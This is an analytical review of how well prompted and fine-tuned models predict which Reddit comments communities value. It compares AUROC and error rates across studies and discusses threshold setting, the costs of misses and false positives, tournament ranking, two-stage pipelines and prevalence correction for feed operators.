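The local versions did slightly better even though each had only a fifteenth as many training comments. Goyal and colleagues conclude that detecting valued comments requires models for specific communities. This is reasonable for logistic regression, but the encoders gained only 0.01 from full local training. Pooled ModernBERT was 0.15 ahead of zero-shot GPT-4o, so most of the gain from training did not require a separate model for each community.

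A large encoder can probably recognise a community from a comment's vocabulary and adjust its prediction, which logistic regression can do only crudely. The pooled scores may also be slightly too low. If the researchers calculated them over all 15 communities at once, the model had to rank gaming comments against legal advice, unlike the local models.

These results don't show how well a pooled model would do in a community whose votes it wasn't trained on. DialogRPT, which was trained on votes from across Reddit but not on VASTU's training data, reached only 0.59, so an operator starting a new forum should not expect a model trained on other forums to reach 0.73.

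In the BERT rows, training only the last two layers gave nearly all the benefit of training the whole network. BERT's general knowledge of language was apparently good enough for this task once training had changed how the top layers used it.

### What the classifiers learned from the votes

The SHAP analysis of XGBoost gives some idea of how communities differ. SHAP adds a comment's features to a prediction in many orders and averages the change each feature makes. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that comment and its average prediction.

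Prosocial language (agreement, politeness and support) contributed +0.121 on average in advice communities, −0.056 in gaming and −0.048 in science. Questions contributed +0.049 in question-and-answer communities and −0.067 in advice communities, where most readers want an answer. If these values are in log-odds, as is usual for XGBoost, they are small. A contribution of +0.121 would raise a 50% chance of being valued to 53%, and −0.056 would lower it to about 49%.

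Goyal and colleagues take the negative values to mean that gaming and science communities penalise prosocial language, but there is another possible explanation. In a simple linear model, a feature's contribution is

weight × (value in this comment − average value)

If politeness helps comments equally everywhere but gamers are less polite than other users, a pooled model would give the average gaming comment a negative contribution for its lack of politeness, even though politeness would have helped it. The researchers could rule out this explanation by checking whether the contribution falls as a gaming comment becomes more prosocial.

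Their checks show that the pattern is stable but don't test their interpretation of it. The features' order of importance was similar across models trained on different parts of the data (average rank correlation 0.86) and across the three subreddits in each topic (0.71). Their interpretation gets better support from their earlier study of Reddit's values, which compared comments within each subreddit and often found the same penalty.

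### Better ranking without a better balance of errors

A fine-tuned model can rank comments better than a prompted one and still misclassify most of the comments that the community values. The last column below gives the range of false-negative rates consistent with each published F1 on a balanced test, if the classifier does at least as well as chance.

| Classifier | AUROC | F1 | Valued comments rejected |
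|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.58 | 0.41 | 65–74% |
| Gemma-3-4B with LoRA | 0.65 | 0.42 | 64–73% |
| Qwen3-4B with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.43 | 62–73% |
| XLNet, encoder frozen, pooled | 0.65 | 0.65 | 7–52% |

Gemma and the frozen XLNet ranked comments equally well, but Gemma rejected many more of the valued ones. Training only a small output network on balanced data gave XLNet a reasonable balance of errors.

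Gemma's caution is surprising because half of its training comments were HIGH as well. It made only one pass through them, which may not have been enough to override the phrase "top 5%" if that was still in its prompt. Other language models have lost their bias toward one label after fine-tuning. For example, Mistral-NeMo's criterion fell to about zero when Zhan and colleagues trained it on Reddit removals with LoRA. So Gemma's errors are probably due to VASTU's set-up or its F1 calculation, not to a general limit of small language models.

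If Gemma's F1 is right, an operator could fix much of the problem without more training by comparing the probabilities of the two answers and accepting a comment at a lower probability of HIGH. With normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.65 and a neutral threshold give false-negative and false-positive rates of about 39% each and an F1 of 0.61.

Adding the parent comment and a description of the community raised the best AUROC for a fine-tuned small model from 0.65 to 0.71, a larger gain than GPT-4o's. Training may teach a model which features of a conversation matter to voters, such as whether a reply answers the question. With this context, the small models did better than local logistic regression and came within 0.03 of ModernBERT, which did not see the parent comment.

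It is unclear whether Goyal and colleagues trained Gemma on each community separately. They describe community-specific training in their methods section, but in their limitations section they leave community-specific LoRA to future work. If they pooled comments across communities, separate training might improve the small models a little further.

### The same model before and after training

VASTU compares prompted GPT-4o with fine-tuned models from other families, so some of the difference could come from the models themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, avoided this by both prompting and fine-tuning GPT-4o. The model rated how strongly posts from the social network X expressed each of 19 values from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition or humility. The researchers also had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts, usually about six people per post.

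The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people largely agreed. On other posts, they measured how closely the order of the model's 19 ratings matched the order of an individual's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Compared with an individual's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
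| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

Prompted GPT-4o agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. After fine-tuning, it agreed with them about as well as the average of eight or more other raters did. The adjustment in the last row used each person's answers to 25 other questions, and it shows that some of the disagreement between people was predictable.

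Some of the gain may come from learning how people use the scale. Most posts express few of the 19 values, and this measure is sensitive to small changes in low ratings, so a model could improve just by learning when to answer zero. The study also measured which values people saw in a post, not whether they liked it. Still, it gives a reason to doubt VASTU's values prompt, which relied on GPT-4o without fine-tuning to identify Schwartz's values in a comment.

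In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) made a similar comparison with a task closer to predicting approval. Models read short descriptions of research ideas and predicted which of four journal tiers had published the resulting article. Across eight fields and three models, fine-tuning on 2,000 to 5,600 examples per field raised accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points, from near the 25% expected by chance.

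Fine-tuning improved the ranking of ideas less than it improved sorting them into tiers. In management research, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached 55% accuracy on the four tiers, while untrained models were at about chance. But when shown two ideas and asked which was better, untrained GPT-4.1 was already right 76% of the time, and fine-tuning raised this only to 84%. The untrained model could often identify the better idea but not where one tier ended and the next began. The same may be true of a model that has to decide what counts as HIGH in a particular subreddit.

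### How noisy votes limit the scores

No classifier can predict the part of a vote count that depends on luck, such as how many people happened to see the comment. The first version of VASTU included "voting noise" as a seventh type of GPT-4o mistake, but the later version lists only six.

The effect of pure luck on AUROC is easy to calculate. Suppose luck has put a share *e* of the comments in each class of a balanced test into the wrong class. A classifier that would have an AUROC of *A* with correct labels then scores

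observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*A* − 0.5)

Nobody has measured *e* for VASTU, but if it were 20%, a perfect judge of the text would score only 0.80. ModernBERT's score of 0.74 would correspond to 0.90 with correct labels, and GPT-4o's 0.58 would correspond to 0.63. Luck therefore moves every score towards 0.5 and shrinks the measured gap between good and bad classifiers.

Scores rise when the labels are more extreme. When Goyal and colleagues raised the cut-off for HIGH from the 90th percentile to the 99th, ModernBERT's AUROC went from 0.70 to 0.79 and GPT-4o's from 0.57 to 0.64. This could be because fewer comments are mislabelled or, as the researchers propose, because the most popular comments are more distinctive.

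Other influences on votes are predictable, and these help only the trained models. If posts about a big news event draw large crowds, a trained classifier can learn that comments mentioning the event tend to score well, whatever their quality. The correction on r/WritingPrompts, from 0.79 to about 0.73, estimates how much such influences help. The estimate depends partly on which signals a language model labeled irrelevant, and some of them, such as a preference for a genre, could reasonably count as taste.

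If the same correction applied to VASTU, ModernBERT's lead over GPT-4o would shrink from 0.16 to 0.10. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers may also understate its ranking ability, and correcting for that alone reduced the gap to 0.08 in the earlier estimate. Both corrections together would leave a gap of about 0.02. Each is very rough, and the first comes from stories instead of comments, but they show that we can't tell from VASTU alone how much better trained models are at judging taste.

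### Pairs of comments, and what happens a year later

Asking a model which of two comments got more votes avoids the need for the threshold. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) used this test in *PrefPalette* on 45 subreddits, with up to 100,000 pairs from each. Prompted GPT-4o was right 57.9% of the time, and 57.8% when the prompt asked for reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 56.3%. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the votes scored 80.9%.

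Guessing would give 50%, so this is good evidence that GPT-4o's problem goes beyond reluctance to say yes. But the trained model's lead again comes only partly from learning the community's taste. Adding information about when comments appeared raised its accuracy from 80.9% to 83.7%. In r/AskOuija, where people spell out answers one letter per comment, the model without that information still scored 89%. A single letter gives the model very little to judge, so it had probably learned how threads there usually unfold.

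The lead may also shrink quickly. Li and colleagues trained their models on data from 2022 and tested them on comments from January 2023. The Llama model's score fell from 80.9% to 56.2%, below GPT-4o's score on the original test. The models that had also learned from posting times dropped less, and the best fell from 84.9% to 69.3%. GPT-4o has no published score for the later comments, so its score could be lower too.

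VASTU has no comparable test. Its first version says only that the split between training and test data is balanced by community, so the test comments come from the same nine months as the training comments and perhaps from the same threads. An operator should expect lower scores on next year's comments and should test on data newer than the training data.

Gong and colleagues found a smaller decline over a longer period. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 classified 46.7% of the ideas from 2025 correctly, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent articles. The older model put about 50% too many ideas in the top tier, which the researchers attribute to rising standards. Resetting the threshold on recent examples might therefore recover some of the loss. In the 2026 paper *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, a judge model trained on the research community's citations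 also did better than strong prompted models, and it was still better on papers from later years.

### Which newer models have been tested?

Published tests of prompted models on Reddit votes mostly cover models from 2024 and 2025. The newest model in VASTU was GPT-5-mini. *LitBench* (2025) used pairs of stories from Reddit, and its best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the preferred story 73% of the time. Trained models did better on this test too. Claude's score is still far above GPT-4o's 57.9% on pairs of comments, perhaps because a whole story gives a model more to judge.

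*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers the widest range of communities, with 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. Each of 17 models received a profile of the community and had to pick the reply that its members preferred, usually from about four. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, and the models scored between 30% and 40%. DeepSeek-V3 did best at 40%, followed by GPT-4o at 39%, while Grok-4 scored 37%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 32%, though a limit on its output length may have cut off its reasoning.

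Accuracy was lower in small communities, which presumably appear less in the models' training data. Giving the models conversations from the community instead of a summary helped. Operators of small forums may therefore gain the most from local data, even if they only put it in the prompt.

The closest test of 2026 models is the one that had them sort ideas into journal tiers. Averaged over the eight fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 34% of the time and GPT-5.5 31%. In management, Gong and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and other models from early 2026, and none was right more than 39% of the time. These models did not lean towards rejection. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the ideas in a single tier, and GPT-5.5 used only the two middle tiers.

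A model that tends to choose the middle still misses the best items. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised only 11% of the top-tier ideas and 3% of the bottom-tier ones, compared with 63% and 69% for the best fine-tuned model in each field. When comparing pairs, however, Gemini was right 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 79%, not far below fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at 84%. Newer models may therefore be fairly good at comparing two comments even if they remain poor at deciding which are good enough.

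None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Gupta and Tanwisuth included in their work on refusals. Running those models on VASTU would be cheap, but its comments are about ten years old, and a new model may have been trained on some of them, possibly with their scores. A better test would use recent comments and ask each model both to classify them and to choose between the two comments in a pair.

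## What do the two kinds of error cost when comments are selected for readers?

In an ordinary thread, where perhaps 5% of comments are valued, most of the comments that either prompted models or trained classifiers accept are false positives. Prompted models miss more of the valued comments, which matters most when a rejected comment won't be considered again. False positives from trained classifiers matter most when accepted comments receive a badge or a prize.

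### 10,000 comments, 500 of them valued

Suppose two classifiers judge 10,000 comments, of which the community valued 500. Classifier A has the recall (29%) and false-positive rate (13%) estimated earlier for GPT-4o with VASTU's plain prompt. Classifier B has a recall of 68% and a false-positive rate of 32%, roughly what ModernBERT would have at a neutral threshold. The last row assumes normal curves of equal spread.

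| Classifier | Comments accepted | Valued comments found | Non-valued comments accepted | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1,380 | 145 | 1,235 | 10.5% |
| B | 3,380 | 340 | 3,040 | 10.1% |
| B, with a higher threshold | 1,380 | about 200 | about 1,180 | about 15% |

B has far higher recall than A and similar precision, but neither comparison is fair because B accepts more than twice as many comments. When B's threshold is raised until it accepts 1,380 comments, as many as A, it finds about 200 valued comments and A finds 145. Picking 1,380 comments at random would find 69.

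Classifiers should therefore be compared when they accept the same number of comments, ideally the number the operator has room for. If a page can feature 100 comments, about 30 of B's 100 highest-scoring comments would be valued. About 18 of A's would be, but only if A gave graded scores. If A answers only yes or no, the operator has to pick 100 of its 1,380 accepted comments at random, and about 10 of those would be valued.

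Accuracy is a particularly bad guide here, because a program that rejected every comment would classify 95% of them correctly, compared with 84% for A and 68% for B.

Real threads are probably harder to classify than this example. The middle-scoring comments that VASTU leaves out would make up about 2,500 of the 9,500 non-valued comments. Classifiers probably accept a larger share of these than of the low-scoring comments they were tested on.

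### Which error costs more?

Misses do more harm than false positives in the first stage of a feed, because the later stages never receive a rejected comment. A false positive uses only a little extra computing, and a later stage can still remove it. Misses are probably also worse when moderators look for newcomers to welcome. Reading one more mediocre comment takes a moderator a few seconds, but a newcomer whose good first comment gets no response might not come back.

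False positives do more harm when the operator awards prizes or features comments at the top of a page. Members may take a featured comment as an example of what the moderators want, and a prize for a poor comment may annoy people who wrote better ones. *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (Yoon, Bulovic and Miller, 2025) describes a similar choice between errors in medicine. Researchers who study deaths outside hospital want to catch every possible case, while those who recruit patients for a trial want to be sure each one qualifies.

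If an operator can put a rough price on each error, the best rule is to accept a comment when

chance that it is valued > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

With equal-spread normal curves, this adds the two costs to the earlier formula for the best criterion:

c = ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss) ] / d′

where p is the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, (1 − p)/p is 19, so a neutral threshold is best only if a miss costs 19 times as much as a false positive.

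The next table gives the total cost of the errors on the 10,000 comments, counting each false positive as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Reject everything | A | B | B at its best threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2,500 | 3,010 | 3,840 | about 2,350 |
| 9 | 4,500 | 4,430 | 4,480 | about 3,810 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 8,335 | 6,240 | about 6,240 |

With fixed thresholds, A is the best of the first three options only if a miss is between about 8.5 and 9.3 times as bad as a false positive. Below that range, rejecting everything is better, and above it, B is better. B with an adjustable threshold beats A at every weighting in the table. Few operators could say precisely how much worse a miss is, but most could say whether they would read five or fifty poor comments to find one good one.

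### Whose comments get rejected?

A false-negative rate is an average, and the rate may differ between kinds of comment. A's 71% could mean that it misses 71% of every kind of valued comment, or that it misses, say, 90% of the 100 valued comments that contain slang or swearing and 66% of the other 400.

There is little evidence on whether language models reject valued jokes, short remarks and swearing more often than other valued comments. Goyal and colleagues did not measure this for GPT-4o, but they did report GPT-4o-mini's results by topic. Its AUROC was 0.53 for gaming communities, where in-jokes and jargon are common, and 0.59 for politics. The model ranked comments less accurately in gaming communities, but this doesn't show that it rejected more of the valued comments there.

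The effects on people are conjecture. If a model rejects slang and profanity, members who write that way would get fewer rewards and fewer readers, even though their community likes what they write. Newcomers might copy the more formal comments the site features, and the community's style could gradually change. Chance and Chang's results on reclaimed slurs are a reason to take this seriously, although their systems judged whether a use was derogatory, not whether people valued it.

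An operator could check for the problem by comparing the false-negative rates on about 300 valued comments with profanity and 300 without. Samples of that size are enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. Trained classifiers need the same check because they learn from the majority's votes and so may miss comments that only a minority of the community appreciates.

### Setting a threshold

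The cheapest remedy is to replace the model's written answer with a score based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The operator calculates

score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

and accepts comments above a chosen threshold. The model should answer without reasoning first, since reasoning tends to push these scores to the extremes.

The usual threshold of 0.5 may be a poor choice. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) searched for the threshold with the largest gap between recall and the false-positive rate for each combination of model and prompt, and many were close to 0 or 1. This criterion doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is or how common valued comments are, so it would suit a thread with 5% valued comments only if missing one were much worse than selecting a comment that isn't valued.

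*Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much a tuned threshold helps prompted models decide whether to keep a video based on its metadata. The test used 1,047 items and set the thresholds by cross-validation.

| Model | Precision, default → tuned | Recall, default → tuned | F1, default → tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6 | 29.8% → 35.4% | 85.1% → 56.5% | 0.44 → 0.44 |
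| Gemma 4 | 23.2% → 26.1% | 96.1% → 85.7% | 0.37 → 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.9% → 28.5% | 83.8% → 52.6% | 0.32 → 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9% → 28.6% | 93.5% → 60.4% | 0.33 → 0.39 |

These models classified too many videos as positive, the opposite of GPT-4o's error on VASTU. Tuning corrected this but also removed many correct positives, and F1 rose by at most 0.06. Similarly, lowering the threshold of a model that selects too few comments would probably add wrong comments along with right ones.

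A few hundred labelled comments are enough to choose a threshold. With 200 valued and 200 non-valued comments, an operator can estimate a recall of 60% to within about 7 percentage points. A community's past votes can supply these labels, but the operator should sample the two classes separately, because 400 random comments would include only about 20 valued ones. An operator who just needs the best 100 comments can take the 100 with the highest scores, without using labels to set a threshold.

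Prompting the model to avoid one kind of error is less reliable. Yoon and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying which error had worse consequences. On a test of whether sentences were grammatical, a warning against missing acceptable ones raised GPT-4o-mini's recall from 88% to 93%. On a test about claims from clinical trials, the same kind of warning changed nothing. A warning against false positives lowered Llama-3.2-3B's precision on the grammar test from 87% to 76%.

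### Ranking comments instead of judging each one

Some commercial models don't give access to probabilities. Yoon and colleagues' alternative needs only written answers. The model compares two items at a time, and the winner takes points from the loser under the Elo system that chess players use. Each item starts with a rating of about 1,000. After a comparison, item A's new rating is

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

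The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are the two old ratings. When the ratings are equal, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. After enough rounds, the ratings rank all the items, and the operator can accept as many from the top as needed.

| Model and test | F1, yes-or-no answers | F1, tournament |
|---|---:|---:|
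| Llama-3.2-3B, grammar | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, grammar | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trial claims | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trial claims | 0.70 | 0.75 |

These gains are somewhat inflated, because Yoon and colleagues picked the best cut-off and the best round using the same items they then scored. The largest gain also comes partly from accepting more sentences. The published scores imply that about 69% of the grammar sentences were acceptable, so a program that accepted all of them would have an F1 of about 0.82. But Llama's tournament ranking also separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than its yes-or-no answers did. The AUROC was 0.83 for the tournament, compared with a calculated value of about 0.68 for the answers.

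The results levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. For 10,000 comments, that would take 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons, and larger sets may need more rounds. A tournament also can't make up for knowledge the model lacks. In the PrefPalette study, GPT-4o picked the more upvoted of two Reddit comments only 58% of the time, so a ranking built from its choices would still contain many mistakes.

### A cheap first stage and a language model second

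Running a large model on every comment is slow and expensive. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a tool that builds a feed from an interview with the user and uses GPT-5 throughout. Rating the posts takes several minutes. The paper suggests replacing GPT-5 with a cheaper search for relevant posts, followed by a small fine-tuned model that ranks them.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages TikTok uses to find videos that break its rules. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known violations and passes on only the most similar ones, which removes 97.5% of the traffic. A fine-tuned model that reads text and images then scores the rest, using the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the number of automatic actions rose by 41% and precision by 19%. The first stage can miss violations, which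 the second stage cannot recover.

The second model needed fine-tuning. On 50,000 videos that had passed the first stage, it had an AUROC of 0.59 when only prompted, worse than a conventional classifier's 0.65. Fine-tuning raised its AUROC to 0.88.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) gives similar evidence for text. A small encoder checked prompts and responses for unsafe content and sent the cases it was unsure of to XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model. When the share of prompts sent to XGuard rose from 43% to 62%, F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.81. XGuard was the better classifier, as GPT-4o was in the system Activision's researchers built for game chat.

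Goyal and colleagues suggest using a high-recall trained model first and a language model as a final check. The VASTU results weaken the case for this, because the language model is the worse classifier there. Suppose the language model (A) checks the 3,380 comments that the trained model (B) accepted, and its errors are unrelated to B's. It would keep 29% of the 340 valued comments and 13% of the 3,040 others, leaving 99 valued comments among 494 and doubling precision to 20%. But B alone, with its threshold raised until it accepted 494 comments, would find about 105 valued ones. Adding the language model would increase the cost without any benefit, and the result would be even worse if both models tended to miss the same comments.

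Combining graded scores from both models would work better, because a comment that B rates very highly could still be selected even if A gave it a middling score. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best combination has a d′ equal to the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values, or about 1.1. It would find about 125 valued comments among 494.

### Estimating how much valued content a community has

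Operators may also want to count valued comments, for example to see whether a rule change made discussions more constructive. The share of comments that a classifier accepts is a poor estimate, because

observed share = recall × true share + FPR × (1 − true share)

where FPR is the false-positive rate. A accepts 13.8% of the comments in the example and B accepts 33.8%, though the true share is 5% for both. Solving for the true share gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

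true share = (observed share − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

For A this is (0.138 − 0.13)/(0.29 − 0.13) = 0.05, and for B it is (0.338 − 0.32)/(0.68 − 0.32) = 0.05. (If "valued" means the top 5% of scores, the share is fixed in advance and there is nothing to estimate. The correction is for definitions that any number of comments can meet.)

The correction can make a large difference. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) adjusted a classifier's counts for 2,977 British police logs. The estimated share of incidents with signs of homelessness fell from 9.7% to 2.9%, and the share with signs of mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9%.

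It works badly for a weak classifier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result becomes unstable when the gap between recall and the false-positive rate is small. If A's false-positive rate is 13% but the operator believes it is 12%, the estimate rises from 5% to 10.6%. If the operator believes it is 14%, the estimate falls to −1.3%, which is impossible. The same one-point errors with B give 7.6% and 2.3%. To know A's false-positive rate to within one point, the operator would need about 4,300 labelled non-valued comments, far more than are needed to set a threshold.

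An uncorrected share can also be close to the true one by coincidence. GPT-5-mini has an estimated recall of 12% and a false-positive rate of 6%, so if the community valued 5% of comments, the observed share would be 6.3%. If the true share doubled to 10%, the observed share would rise only to 6.6%, and the operator would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

Pinterest uses language models to measure rule-breaking content this way every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that false positives matter most when the content is rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the detections are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to keep false positives low, and applies the correction when the false-positive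 rate exceeds about a tenth of the observed share. For A, the false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of the observed share.

Dobi and colleagues also estimate error rates from random samples of the content they are measuring. An operator who compares communities should estimate these rates separately for each one. In the study of Reddit removals, GPT-4o's false-positive rates in r/askscience and r/science differed so much that the gap could easily hide any real difference between the two communities.

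### What feed systems publish about their errors

X, formerly Twitter, now uses language models to judge posts. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the description released with the code in May 2026, says that a model based on xAI's Grok predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to, share or block each post. The feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these predictions. A separate service, Grox, classifies the content of posts. According to *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a reading of the code by the software developer Aras, Grox gives posts a quality score and a "slop score", and rates replies from 0 to 3.

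The release description gives no error rates for any of these judgements, and Aras found that the prompts were missing too. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) had found similar gaps in the 2025 version, which lacked 13 models, services, lists or settings that its code relied on. X has since published some of its ranking weights, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weight for replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0. These weights show how much each score counts, but without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether Grox undervalues jokes or slang.

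*Alexandria* is a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate how strongly each post expressed any of 78 values, and users chose which values to see more or less of. The researchers checked 12 of the values on about 30 posts each, with five human ratings per post. The model was right about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, with accuracy for individual values ranging from 68.8% to 100%. Its ratings were also closer to the human average than a typical single rater's.

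The researchers also report recall and F1 for each value, which are more useful to an operator than accuracy. These figures are rough, however, because there are only 30 posts per value. If a value was present in 10 of the 30, an observed recall of 70% would be compatible with a true recall of about 40% to 90%.

A model that underrates posts does less harm in a feed that sorts them by graded scores than in one that filters them. MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky with more than 60,000 daily users, scores posts for likely engagement and for how constructive they are. Users set the weight of each score with a slider, as DiResta and Kramer (2026) explain in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. If a model scored every post 0.2 too low on constructiveness, the order of the feed would stay the same, but it would change if the model marked down only the posts with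 jokes or swearing.
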